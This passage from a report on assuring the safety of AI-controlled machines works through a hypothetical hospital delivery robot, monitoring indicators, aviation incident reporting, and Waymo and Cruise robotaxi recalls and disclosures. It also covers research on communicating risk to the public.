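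Humanoid robots fit the existing standards even less well. When an industrial arm loses power, brakes hold its joints in place, but a two-legged robot falls over and may land on the person that cutting the power was meant to protect. In 2025, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Such projects typically take about three years. Until the standard is ready, a maker has to justify its own definition of a safe stop or keep people away from the robot.

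### The hospital robot's route in Europe

| | Roads | Air | Nuclear | Factories and public buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be convinced | Approval authority in Europe; the maker itself in the US unless it needs an exemption | Aviation authority | Nuclear regulator | Usually the maker itself; a notified body for some learned safety functions |
| What the applicant submits | Safety case, audited management system, test evidence | Evidence that it followed an agreed method | Safety case or licence amendment | Technical file and declaration |
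| What can be refused | Approval of the vehicle; permission to operate | Certificate for the aircraft or equipment | Plant modification or licence change | Certificate for the safety function; later, continued sale |
| Position in December 2026 | UN No. 185 open to objections until the end of January 2027 | Learned components excluded from EASA's top two levels; joint standard in draft | Advisory uses under way; no accepted failure rate for AI | New EU law from 20 January 2027; AI Act duties postponed |

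The hospital's robots would take the last route. No. 185 covers road vehicles such as cars, buses and lorries. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN experts have so far concluded only that delivery robots may need their own category in future. The hospital's robots aren't medical devices either, because they carry medicines but don't diagnose or treat anybody. The maker must meet the Machinery Regulation if it puts the robots on the market after 20 January 2027.

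Whether a notified body has to examine the robots depends on whether the vision network performs a safety function. The maker could declare the robot compliant on its own authority if the network only steered and the laser scanner, a conventional device, kept people safe. But the maker's safety case relies on the network to detect 99.5 per cent of the people in the robot's path. If the network missed ten times as many, the robots would injure about ten times as many people with the same scanner. Because its failure would add that much risk, the network looks like a safety function, even if the maker says it only steers.

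The maker could still avoid the outside assessment by arguing that a frozen network isn't self-evolving. The hospital can make assessment by a notified body a condition of purchase without waiting for lawyers to settle this, and ask to see the report as well as the certificate. The notified body will examine the type of robot, not this hospital's corridors. The hospital has its own legal duty to assess the risks to its staff, and its assessor still has to test the floor sensor under the blankets its wards use.

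## Keeping the safety case true after deployment

The hospital's safety case describes one version of the software, working in one building, on the day the assessor accepted the case. After that, the maker will update the vision network, the laundry will buy different blankets, and ward staff will think of new errands for the robots. Any of these changes can make a claim in the safety case false even if the robots keep working, so the hospital needs a way to notice when a claim no longer holds.

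### A limit, an owner and a response

A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a limit. If the limit is breached, a claim in the safety case may be false. The hospital needs an indicator for every assumption that would change the safety case's conclusion if it were wrong. Three of these indicators might look like this (all figures are assumed).

| Claim | What the hospital measures | Limit | Owner | Response |
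|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner makes at most one dangerous motion per 1,000 hours | Dangerous motions in the ceiling recordings | Ten in a week | Maker's safety engineer | Cut top speed to 1 m/s the same day; restore the previous software if an update is the cause |
| Few causes defeat both the planner and the safeguards | Dangerous motions that neither the scanner nor the floor sensor stopped | One | Hospital's safety manager | Withdraw the robots from that ward until the maker has recreated the event |
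| Remote staff can free a stuck robot quickly | Longest wait for an answer | Two minutes | Head of the remote team | Send robots without urgent medicines to their parking bays |

The first limit has to allow for chance variation. At the claimed rate the fleet makes about four dangerous motions a week, so a limit of five would raise an alarm in about a third of all weeks, and people would soon ignore it. A limit of ten would raise a false alarm about once in three years, but if the true rate doubled, it would take about four weeks on average to alert the hospital.

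The second limit can be set at one event because the safety case allows only one such event in ten years. Even if that claim is true, there is about a 10 per cent chance of an event in the first year, so one event is a reason to investigate, not proof that the claim is false. A second event in the same year would be strong evidence against it.

The managers should agree the responses to a breach in advance, because with lunches waiting they will be strongly tempted to call it bad luck. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how organisations monitor and govern AI in use. It found many ways to detect a change in the data or to keep records, but few that connected a warning to a person responsible for acting on it. Many of the studies described only designs or prototypes. The review also notes that a model can get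 worse while ordinary measures of computer health, such as memory use, stay normal.

### What aviation does with a near miss

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood when they could descend and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, passes on such warnings. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential reports to NASA, because few would confess a mistake to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes the names and publishes lessons from the reports. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though accidents and crimes don't qualify. The system has received more than two million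 reports. Since reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may only mean that people are more willing to report, so the reports are more useful for identifying hazards than for measuring how common those hazards are.

When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates independently of the FAA. The NTSB can only make recommendations, but the FAA has to answer them. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, which makes it illegal to fly any aircraft of that type without the required inspection or repair.

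| | American airliners | American driverless cars | Hospital robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential near-miss reports | NASA's system | No industry-wide system | The hospital's own incident log |
| Compulsory reports | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Crashes | Serious injuries, to the workplace safety authority |
| Independent investigation | NTSB, for every accident | NTSB, for cases it selects | No standing investigator |
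| Orders covering a fleet | Airworthiness directive | Recall; state restrictions | Authorities can order an unsafe machine off the market |

NHTSA collects reports of driverless-car crashes through Standing General Order 2021-01, which it amended in 2025. The order applies to the companies it names and is not a permanent regulation. A company has five days to report the more serious crashes. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January.

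The order was still in use in July 2026, and it covers crashes regardless of who caused them. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from that month about a crash in Miami Beach, where another car hit a cyclist and the bicycle slid into a stationary Waymo. Waymo had to report it because the cyclist went to hospital. But a car that drives past a stopped school bus and touches nobody doesn't trigger a crash report, even if it comes close to a child. GlobalAutoRegs describes draft guidance for the UN rules that sets thresholds for which events companies must report.

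The hospital is in a worse position than either industry because its managers may never hear about a robot in another hospital driving over a patient's drip line if nobody gets hurt. They can use the purchase contract to require the maker to report every such event to all its customers, without naming the hospital or the staff involved.

### An assessment that stayed behind

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing designed it for a rare high-speed manoeuvre. It acted only when the wing met the air at a steep angle and the g-force was high, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing's engineers rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, partly because they assumed pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds.

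In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised its limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. One faulty sensor could now set off a much stronger movement, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing concluded that the hazard rating still applied. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the safety assessment sent to the FAA still gave the old limit.

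On 28 October 2018, a bad sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight. The crew recovered by switching off the motor that moved the tail, but they left this out of their written report. The next day, the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA then ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people, and regulators grounded the fleet. The redesigned function compares two sensors and no longer acts repeatedly. Aviation's reporting and binding orders are the best available model for AI, but in this case they led to instructions for pilots when the aircraft needed a new design.

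### A new model every quarter

A learned component may change far more often than an aircraft does. If the robot's maker replaces the vision network every quarter, the fleet runs each version for only 50,000 hours. By the rule of three, a quarter without a serious injury shows only that the rate is below about 6 in 100,000 hours, which is sixty times the target. A version that caused serious injuries at ten times the target rate would have a 61 per cent chance of causing none that quarter.

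Starting with a strong belief that a new version is safe helps very little. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident that it meets the maker's design goal, a clean quarter raises that to only 90.4 per cent under the conservative method used earlier. Koopman makes the same point about robotaxis, whose past record may stop predicting their future one after any software update. The hospital could ask for yearly updates instead, but a clean year would still support only a rate fifteen times the target, and known faults would stay in the robots longer.

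Nearly all the confidence in a new version therefore has to come from evidence about earlier ones. Change control is the procedure for deciding which of that evidence still counts. Suppose the maker offers a network that detects wheelchairs better. An engineer takes the diagram of the argument and marks everything that relied on the old network:

- The stated context, "the frozen network that the maker tested", is no longer true.
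- The month-long ward trial has to be repeated, so the robots would spend a third of every quarter without current evidence about dangerous motions.
- The staged runs at a mannequin still count if the scanner, floor sensor and brakes are the same.
- The review of shared causes has to be repeated, since the new network may fail in steam or under blankets where the old one didn't.

The hospital's own changes need the same treatment. The purchasing office will know about new blankets weeks before one appears in the network's input, so it should tell the safety manager before ordering them. A taller or heavier load can lengthen the stopping distance, which affects every separation figure in the safety case.

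Some changes can be agreed in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the manufacturer of an AI medical device submit a plan that lists future changes and the tests each must pass. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The hospital could likewise allow the maker to retrain the network on more pictures, but require a new assessment if the maker moved a camera or let the network override the speed limits on the map.

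### What carries over, and when it doesn't

The easiest evidence to get comes from regression tests, in which the maker runs the new version on everything the old one passed, plus every failure seen in service. The maker needs to compare the results case by case. If the old network missed 50 of the 10,000 test encounters and the new one misses 46, the new one looks better, but 12 of those 46 may be people the old network detected. The tests also become less informative as the maker keeps using the same set to choose versions, so some of the encounters have to be new each time.

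In shadow running, the new network receives the robot's camera images while the old one still drives. Engineers then examine the moments when the two disagree. In two weeks, the fleet would meet about 1,500 people who stay in its path, with no risk to them from the new network, but only about three of them would be lying on the floor. Shadow running also can't show what would have happened if the new network had been driving. If it would have turned left sooner, for example, the cameras don't record the people it would have met on that route.

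After that, the maker can release the version to a few robots before the rest. Five robots running for two weeks cover about 770 hours, and even if they made no dangerous motions, that would rule out only a rate above four per 1,000 hours. Staged release is valuable mainly because it exposes fewer people to a bad version. The maker must keep the old version ready to restore, and the early release should include a difficult ward.

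Evidence about a protective function is most likely to stay valid after an update if the function itself hasn't changed. A laser scanner doesn't depend on which network is driving, so an update to the network can't stop it from detecting a wall. But an update can change which dangerous motions the scanner has to stop. Suppose a new version halves the number of dangerous motions, and every one it eliminates involved a person standing upright. Injuries would hardly fall, because the scanner would have stopped nearly all of those motions anyway. A version that made only two more dangerous motions a year, both towards people under thick blankets whom the scanner may miss, could raise injuries to many times the limit while barely changing the total number of dangerous motions.

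### A new prediction method and an old rule

Waymo's software has a rule against holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. The rule did no known harm at school buses until the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The software could now treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while the red lights were still flashing, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had assumed that an old rule would stay safe when a different part of the software changed. A regression test that checked only whether the car stopped would have passed the new release.

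The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, while investigating a rise in such events. By then outsiders had noticed too. In one case that NHTSA examined, a car stopped and then drove around the front of a bus, close to children getting off. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. With the cars covering about two million miles a week, the agency judged that earlier cases were likely.

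Waymo's safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, and all 3,067 vehicles had it by 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the way for another vehicle over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the fault and no collisions.

The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The software had waited, as the fix intended, but the human safeguard failed.

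In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had counted happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but a car can be cited only if a camera or a police officer catches it. The original fix evidently wasn't enough, and it is unclear whether later changes were.

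Stopping operations at certain times would have been a quicker remedy, because it would have kept the cars away from school buses and removed the hazard whatever its cause. Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, had asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times, as requested, and about a letter that listed 19 incidents in Austin.

### When every car asks for help at once

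Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm it is safe to go and wait for the answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission that its cars managed for the first few hours. From about 5 p.m., requests far exceeded their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions.

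The arrangement depended on requests arriving a few at a time. That is reasonable when cars run into problems independently, but a power cut caused hundreds of cars to send requests at once. This was a common-cause failure. Another company had already had one, when an overloaded mobile network stopped several of its robotaxis together.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more by the 829 cars that drove in the affected area. It says that some were ordinary traffic delays and that in more than 96 per cent of the stops the car drove on by itself. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to be a count of stops rather than cars. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo blocked its way. The city recorded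 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., but most reports of trouble came in the next two hours, because the cars were still on the streets. It has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly rise. The alert is effectively a safety performance indicator, although it isn't called one. Waymo can also mark an area as having no power, so that cars there ask for help less often. These changes address the right cause, but they have not yet been shown to work in a power cut of similar size.

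The hospital has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Suppose the wireless network fails for a minute and all fifty robots then ask for help. Three remote staff, spending 40 seconds on each robot, would take about eleven minutes to reach the last one. That robot could be standing at a fire exit that has to be clear in 30 seconds. Letting robots leave such places without asking fixes this.

### A fix that had to be made again

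Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes led to the strongest official response of the three. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of known closures. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones into lanes under construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard.

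Waymo found both groups of events through internal reviews within days and took its cars off freeways again. It then updated the software so that the cars would recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when uncertain. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The fix failed. Eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more cars entered a construction zone on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of the workers in those zones (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo stopped freeway driving nationally and recalled all 4,488 vehicles. Nobody was hurt, and in late November the company was still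 working on a remedy (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

In both the school-bus and freeway faults, two reasonable aims conflicted, such as avoiding a hazard and staying out of a closed lane, and the software prioritized the wrong one. Testing each aim separately can miss such faults. The hospital's robot has similar conflicts, for example between clearing a fire exit and keeping its distance from the people crowding round it. The maker should rerun tests of those conflicts after every update.

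The remedy that worked immediately was to shrink the operational design domain. Waymo did the same after its cars drove onto flooded roads. NHTSA records that the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a permanent fix. Taking cars off a road costs money, but an operator can do it before anyone understands the fault.

Deciding when to let the cars back is harder. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days, so two weeks of the same driving without an incident would be good evidence that a new fix had lowered the rate. It wouldn't show that the problem had gone, and Waymo can't gather that evidence while its cars are off the freeways. The hospital would have the same difficulty after withdrawing robots from a ward, so it should decide beforehand what evidence it would need to let them return. It might require the maker to recreate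 the event 300 times with different light, postures and blankets. Stopping every time would rule out a failure rate above about 1 per cent in scenes like those.

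## Telling regulators, emergency services and the public about risk

If the hospital withdraws its robots from a ward, many people will want to know why. They have different decisions to make, so they need different information.

| Who | What they have to decide | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether the machines may keep running | Everything that happened, including what counts against the company, and what nobody knows yet |
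| Fire crew | How to approach, immobilise and lift a machine | Whether it can move again, how to cut its power, who answers the phone |
| Nurse | What to do when a robot comes near a patient | What the robot can miss, and how to stop it |
| Robotaxi passenger | Whether to ride, and whether to get out if the car stops | How the risk compares with other ways of making that journey, and how to reach a person |
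| Pedestrian or hospital visitor | Where to walk, and whether to object | How the machine behaves around people, and who will act on a complaint |

A passenger who dislikes the risk of a robotaxi can take a bus, but a pedestrian can't avoid robotaxis without avoiding the street, and a hospital visitor can't reach a ward without using the same corridor as the robots. Telling these people about the risk is not the same as getting their consent. The hospital should therefore consult patients and visitors before the robots arrive, while an objection can still change a route.

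### Why one accident can outweigh a good record

*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes surveys in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts' judgments followed the number of deaths fairly closely. Other people also cared about how the deaths would happen.

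Two groups of qualities, dread and unfamiliarity, explained much of the difference. Dread is greater when a hazard seems uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, or falls on people who don't share the benefits. Unfamiliar hazards are those that are new, invisible or poorly understood. A hospital robot is unlikely to kill many people at once, but it is new, and the patients it might injure gain little from cheaper deliveries.

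Slovic also explained why the number of victims is a poor predictor of how the public will react. A train crash can kill many people without much wider disturbance because people understand railways. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can have a huge effect if people take it as a sign that worse accidents will follow. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain how minor events grow into major public concerns as hazards interact with psychology, institutions and culture.

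Judging other machines by one machine's failure is often good reasoning when software controls them, though engineers sometimes treat this reaction as an error to correct. While one careless driver is weak evidence about other drivers, a robotaxi that makes a dangerous mistake usually runs the same software as the rest of its fleet, so people are right to ask whether the others would do the same.

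### Starting from the decision

*Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) reviews twenty years of mistakes in the field, which Fischhoff called natural and even intelligent. According to Focus on Floods' summary, communicators first got the numbers right, then told people the numbers, then explained them. Next they pointed out that people had accepted similar risks before, and that the new one was a good deal. Eventually they learned to treat people nicely and make them partners. Many technology companies still seem to be at the stage of telling people that they offer a good deal.

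Fischhoff and others developed a more practical method, which starts by finding out what people already believe and what they have to decide. They tested it on radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses. Interviews showed that some householders thought radon contaminated a house permanently, which would leave little reason to test for it. *Communicating Risk to the Public* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1992) compared brochures based on the interviews with a government brochure. About half the readers of the government brochure didn't know how to fix a high radon level or thought it impossible, while nearly everyone who read the other brochures knew that a contractor could fix it.

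The hospital could interview a dozen nurses before writing its instructions. Several might believe that the robot's blue light means it has seen them, when it only means that the motor is on. A leaflet of accurate injury rates would not correct that belief, and a nurse who held it might turn her back on a moving robot.

### Frequencies, comparisons and ranges

People solve more risk problems correctly when the numbers are given as counts of people instead of probabilities. In 1995, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students problems such as working out how likely a patient with a positive test was to have the disease. The students solved 16 per cent of the problems with probabilities and 46 per cent with counts. A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found a similar gain but much lower scores, rising from about 4 to 24 per cent, so most people still got the answer wrong even with counts.

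Counts also make it easier to see why the previously described detector of unfamiliar pictures in the robot raises mostly false alarms. Out of a million pictures, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 9,999.

A Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues (2011) combined 35 studies of how to present health statistics. People understood frequencies better than percentages, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. Relative reductions ("half the risk") persuaded people more than absolute ones ("one fewer in a thousand"), again by about 0.7, but did not clearly improve understanding. A company that advertises only a relative reduction is therefore using the more persuasive form.

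Frequencies can mislead too. Yamagishi (1997) found that students rated a disease as riskier when it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 in 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. Using the same denominator throughout avoids this problem.

Comparisons with other risks are harder to get right. A 1988 manual for managers of chemical plants ranked types of comparison by how acceptable the public would find them. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) asked four groups of people to rate 14 comparisons from the manual and found that their ratings didn't match its ranking. Slovic and the manual's other writers replied that the test hadn't reproduced the setting they had in mind, in which people are angry and distrustful. Whoever is right, the hospital should try a comparison on a few patients before printing it. A patient who didn't choose the robot, for example, may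 be annoyed to read that it is "safer than crossing the road", which is a risk people choose to take.

Companies often leave out uncertainty for fear of looking incompetent. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range reduced trust in the number only slightly, while vague wording, such as saying the figure might be higher or lower, reduced it more. The experiments used topics such as unemployment and migration, so they are only indirect evidence about communicating the risks of AI-controlled equipment. They do suggest that publishing "between one and nine" would reduce trust less than publishing "about three, though this is uncertain".

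### The same crash with nobody at the wheel

People seem to judge a crash more harshly when a computer was driving. Liu, Du and Xu (2019) ran five experiments with 1,267 participants, who read about crashes that differed only in whether a person or a computer was driving. Participants tended to rate the crash as more severe when a computer was driving, whether the crash injured or killed someone and whether or not the car had caused it.

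Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants to assign blame in hypothetical cases where a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, participants blamed the machine less than the person. But De Freitas and colleagues, in three experiments with 2,677 people, found that participants held the maker of an automated car more liable than a human driver even when another vehicle was at fault. Participants were also more inclined to imagine what the automated car could have done differently.

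All these experiments used invented stories, and readers with nothing at stake may react differently from a victim's family. Companies that plan to defend themselves by blaming somebody else should still take the results as a warning. Koopman argues that a company should ask whether its car did everything reasonable to avoid the crash, rather than who was to blame. If the car could have stopped for a driver running a red light and didn't, its maker has a problem to fix.

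### What a seven-point scale can tell people

The nuclear industry has tried to make accidents easier to understand with the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. Events with no safety significance are rated 0. Three Mile Island was rated 5 and Chernobyl 7. Officials rate an event by its effect on people and the environment, the loss of barriers inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed.

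The scale worked badly during the Fukushima accident in 2011. On 12 March, the day after the tsunami, the Japanese regulator provisionally rated the accident at level 4, an accident with local consequences. That evening the government ordered everyone within 20 km of the plant to leave. Within days the head of the French regulator publicly called it a level 6. Japan raised its rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April.

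Most of the radioactive release from Fukushima happened in March, but officials took until April to estimate it. To anyone following the news, the accident seemed to have become a thousand times worse in a month. The final rating was also the highest on the scale, so it put Fukushima level with Chernobyl, even though the Japanese authorities then estimated that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactive material.

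The INES manual warns against using the scale to decide on emergency measures. The scale sums up an event once people understand it, and a family deciding whether to leave home can't wait that long. More than 70 countries use INES, which shows that officials find it convenient, but there is very little evidence that it helps the public judge an event correctly. A similar scale for robots would have the same weakness in the first hours after an event, when people would want it most.

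The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines, *Effective Risk Communication* (2004), tell staff to find out what an audience is worried about before drafting anything. Guidance from 2011 adds a technique called message mapping, in which officials prepare three short messages for each likely question, totalling about 27 words or nine seconds of speech. Those limits come from studying what newspapers and broadcasters quote, so they help officials get quoted but don't necessarily help people understand the message.

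The commission also publishes event notices, inspection reports and colour-coded scores for every plant. This lets outsiders check its work, but a simple score can give false reassurance. Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had green scores in early 2002, shortly before workers found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of its reactor.

### Twenty feet on Fifth Street

The robotaxi collision used earlier to show how a "proceed" command can come too early happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The car belonged to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). Much of what is known comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultants Exponent. Cruise (2024) commissioned both and filed them with California's utilities commission.

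At about 9.29 p.m., a woman crossing Fifth Street against a red signal paused in the lane next to the Cruise robotaxi's. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking, threw her into the robotaxi's path and drove away. The robotaxi had been tracking the woman and the Nissan, and its predictions were consistent with a collision between them, but it didn't predict that she would end up in its lane. She landed there about 0.8 seconds before it reached her. It began to brake a quarter of a second before the impact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

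Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to locate a collision detected only her raised leg, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to pull over after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software did not register this. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off again at up to 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet. The software never identified that a person was underneath, and the car finally stopped because its wheels were turning at inconsistent rates.

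Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one wouldn't have driven on without checking what had happened. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) disputes the first point and identifies several ways the car could have avoided hitting her. The disagreement depends partly on which moment the analysis starts from. Exponent calculated whether the car could have stopped once the Nissan had hit her, but a cautious driver might have slowed earlier, on seeing someone standing in the next lane with a car coming at her.

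Some people working for Cruise knew about the dragging almost at once. A remote assistant later recalled seeing and hearing "the bumps", and a contractor photographed a trail of blood on the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that the company's crisis team still had to work this out for itself early the next morning. An engineer posted the finding at 3.45 a.m., and it was discussed at a 6 a.m. meeting attended by more than 100 people, after which Cruise spent the day briefing people.

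| Who | Briefing on 3 October | What they learned about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | From the early hours | Cruise showed a clip that ended at the impact and said the car came to a complete stop |
| Mayor's office | Morning video call | Full video over a poor connection, with no explanation |
| NHTSA | 10.30 a.m. | The video cut out; Cruise sent a full copy at 1.40 p.m. but left the dragging out of two written reports |
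| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | 11.30 a.m. | Nobody mentioned it; the two sides dispute which video Cruise played; full copy ten days later |
| City police, fire and transport officials | 3.30 p.m. | They watched the full video several times, asked, and got a straight answer |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Phone call around midday | Nothing until 19 October |

### Letting the video speak for itself

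Cruise's staff planned to play the video and wait for questions. The car's second movement was the "biggest issue candidly", according to notes from their preparation for the NHTSA meeting. They had an answer ready, but the officials hadn't seen the movement, so nobody asked about it. After the DMV meeting, according to second-hand accounts, one participant said they were lucky that nobody had asked. Once the video played properly at the afternoon meeting, city officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it had.

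Executives were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed the robotaxi and didn't mention the Nissan. Correcting those stories was legitimate, but after learning about the dragging, the company kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately. One employee told the lawyers that leaders had refused to amend an earlier public statement because they would "lose credibility". When a *Forbes* reporter asked about the dragging on 5 October, Cruise chose not to answer, and the magazine published the story the next day.

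The DMV learned about the second movement from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead them. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. The lawyers also didn't interview any of the officials. Their account is still credible on most points, because a company has little reason to pay for a report that invents such embarrassing details, but it is weakest on intent.

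Over the following year, the utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it had withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). The company had first offered $75,000. SFist (2024) reports that regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation and that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million.

NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, added a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports and required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety. In November, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting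 A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The admission makes the company's innocent explanation harder to accept, although it concerns the written report and much of Quinn Emanuel's finding concerns the briefings.

*GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024) reports that GM stopped funding the business in December 2024, after investing more than $10 billion. GM's stated reasons, quoted in Fortune (2024), were growing competition and the time and expense of expanding. GM didn't cite the collision, so we can't conclude that Cruise's silence about the 20-foot drag ended the business. The three fines totaled about $2.1 million, which is trivial beside GM's investment. Losing permission to operate in its home city, just as it was asking to expand there, hurt Cruise far more than the fines did.

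### What the fire crew needs

Firefighters had to lift the car off the woman with heavy rescue tools. According to Cruise's meeting notes, a remote assistant began talking to emergency workers through the car at 9.37 p.m., about eight minutes after the collision. The crew told the assistant several times to disable the car and make sure it wouldn't move. They had good reason to repeat the request, because talking to someone in Arizona gave them little evidence that the driverless car would stay still.

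Companies have since put more effort into training. Waymo said in December 2025 that it had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers. That number measures effort, but it would be more useful to know how long a crew trained months earlier takes to immobilise a car in the dark. A California law has also required companies since July 2026 to run a dedicated emergency phone line and to direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of an official's message, a time limit that is easy to test.

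The hospital can put a card showing the power switch, brake-release handle, battery and robot's weight at its main entrance and on every robot. It should then invite the local fire crew to free a mannequin from under a robot without help. If half the crew can't find the switch within 30 seconds, the maker should move it before anyone prints more cards.

### London's argument about whom to believe

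Several companies have been testing automated cars in London and hope to carry passengers soon. The national government issues the permits, but the city's transport authority, Transport for London (TfL), has to consent. *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), a report by the London Assembly Transport Committee, found considerable uncertainty about the claimed benefits. The committee heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there and questioned the operators' safety claims. Its members weren't convinced that results from American cities would apply to London's streets. They also heard about cars driving hesitantly and poorly coordinated dealings with emergency services, and want TfL to require clear plans for sharing data.

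A collision that summer had already shown how little people trusted the companies. On 27 June a Waymo car hit a motorcyclist on the Old Kent Road, and people shared a photograph online as proof that automated cars were dangerous. O'Malley (2026), who defends automated cars in a newsletter, asked Waymo about the collision. The company said that a person, whom it called an "autonomous specialist", had been driving the car manually. Some people didn't believe this, and others dismissed all evidence that automated cars are safe as "marketing".

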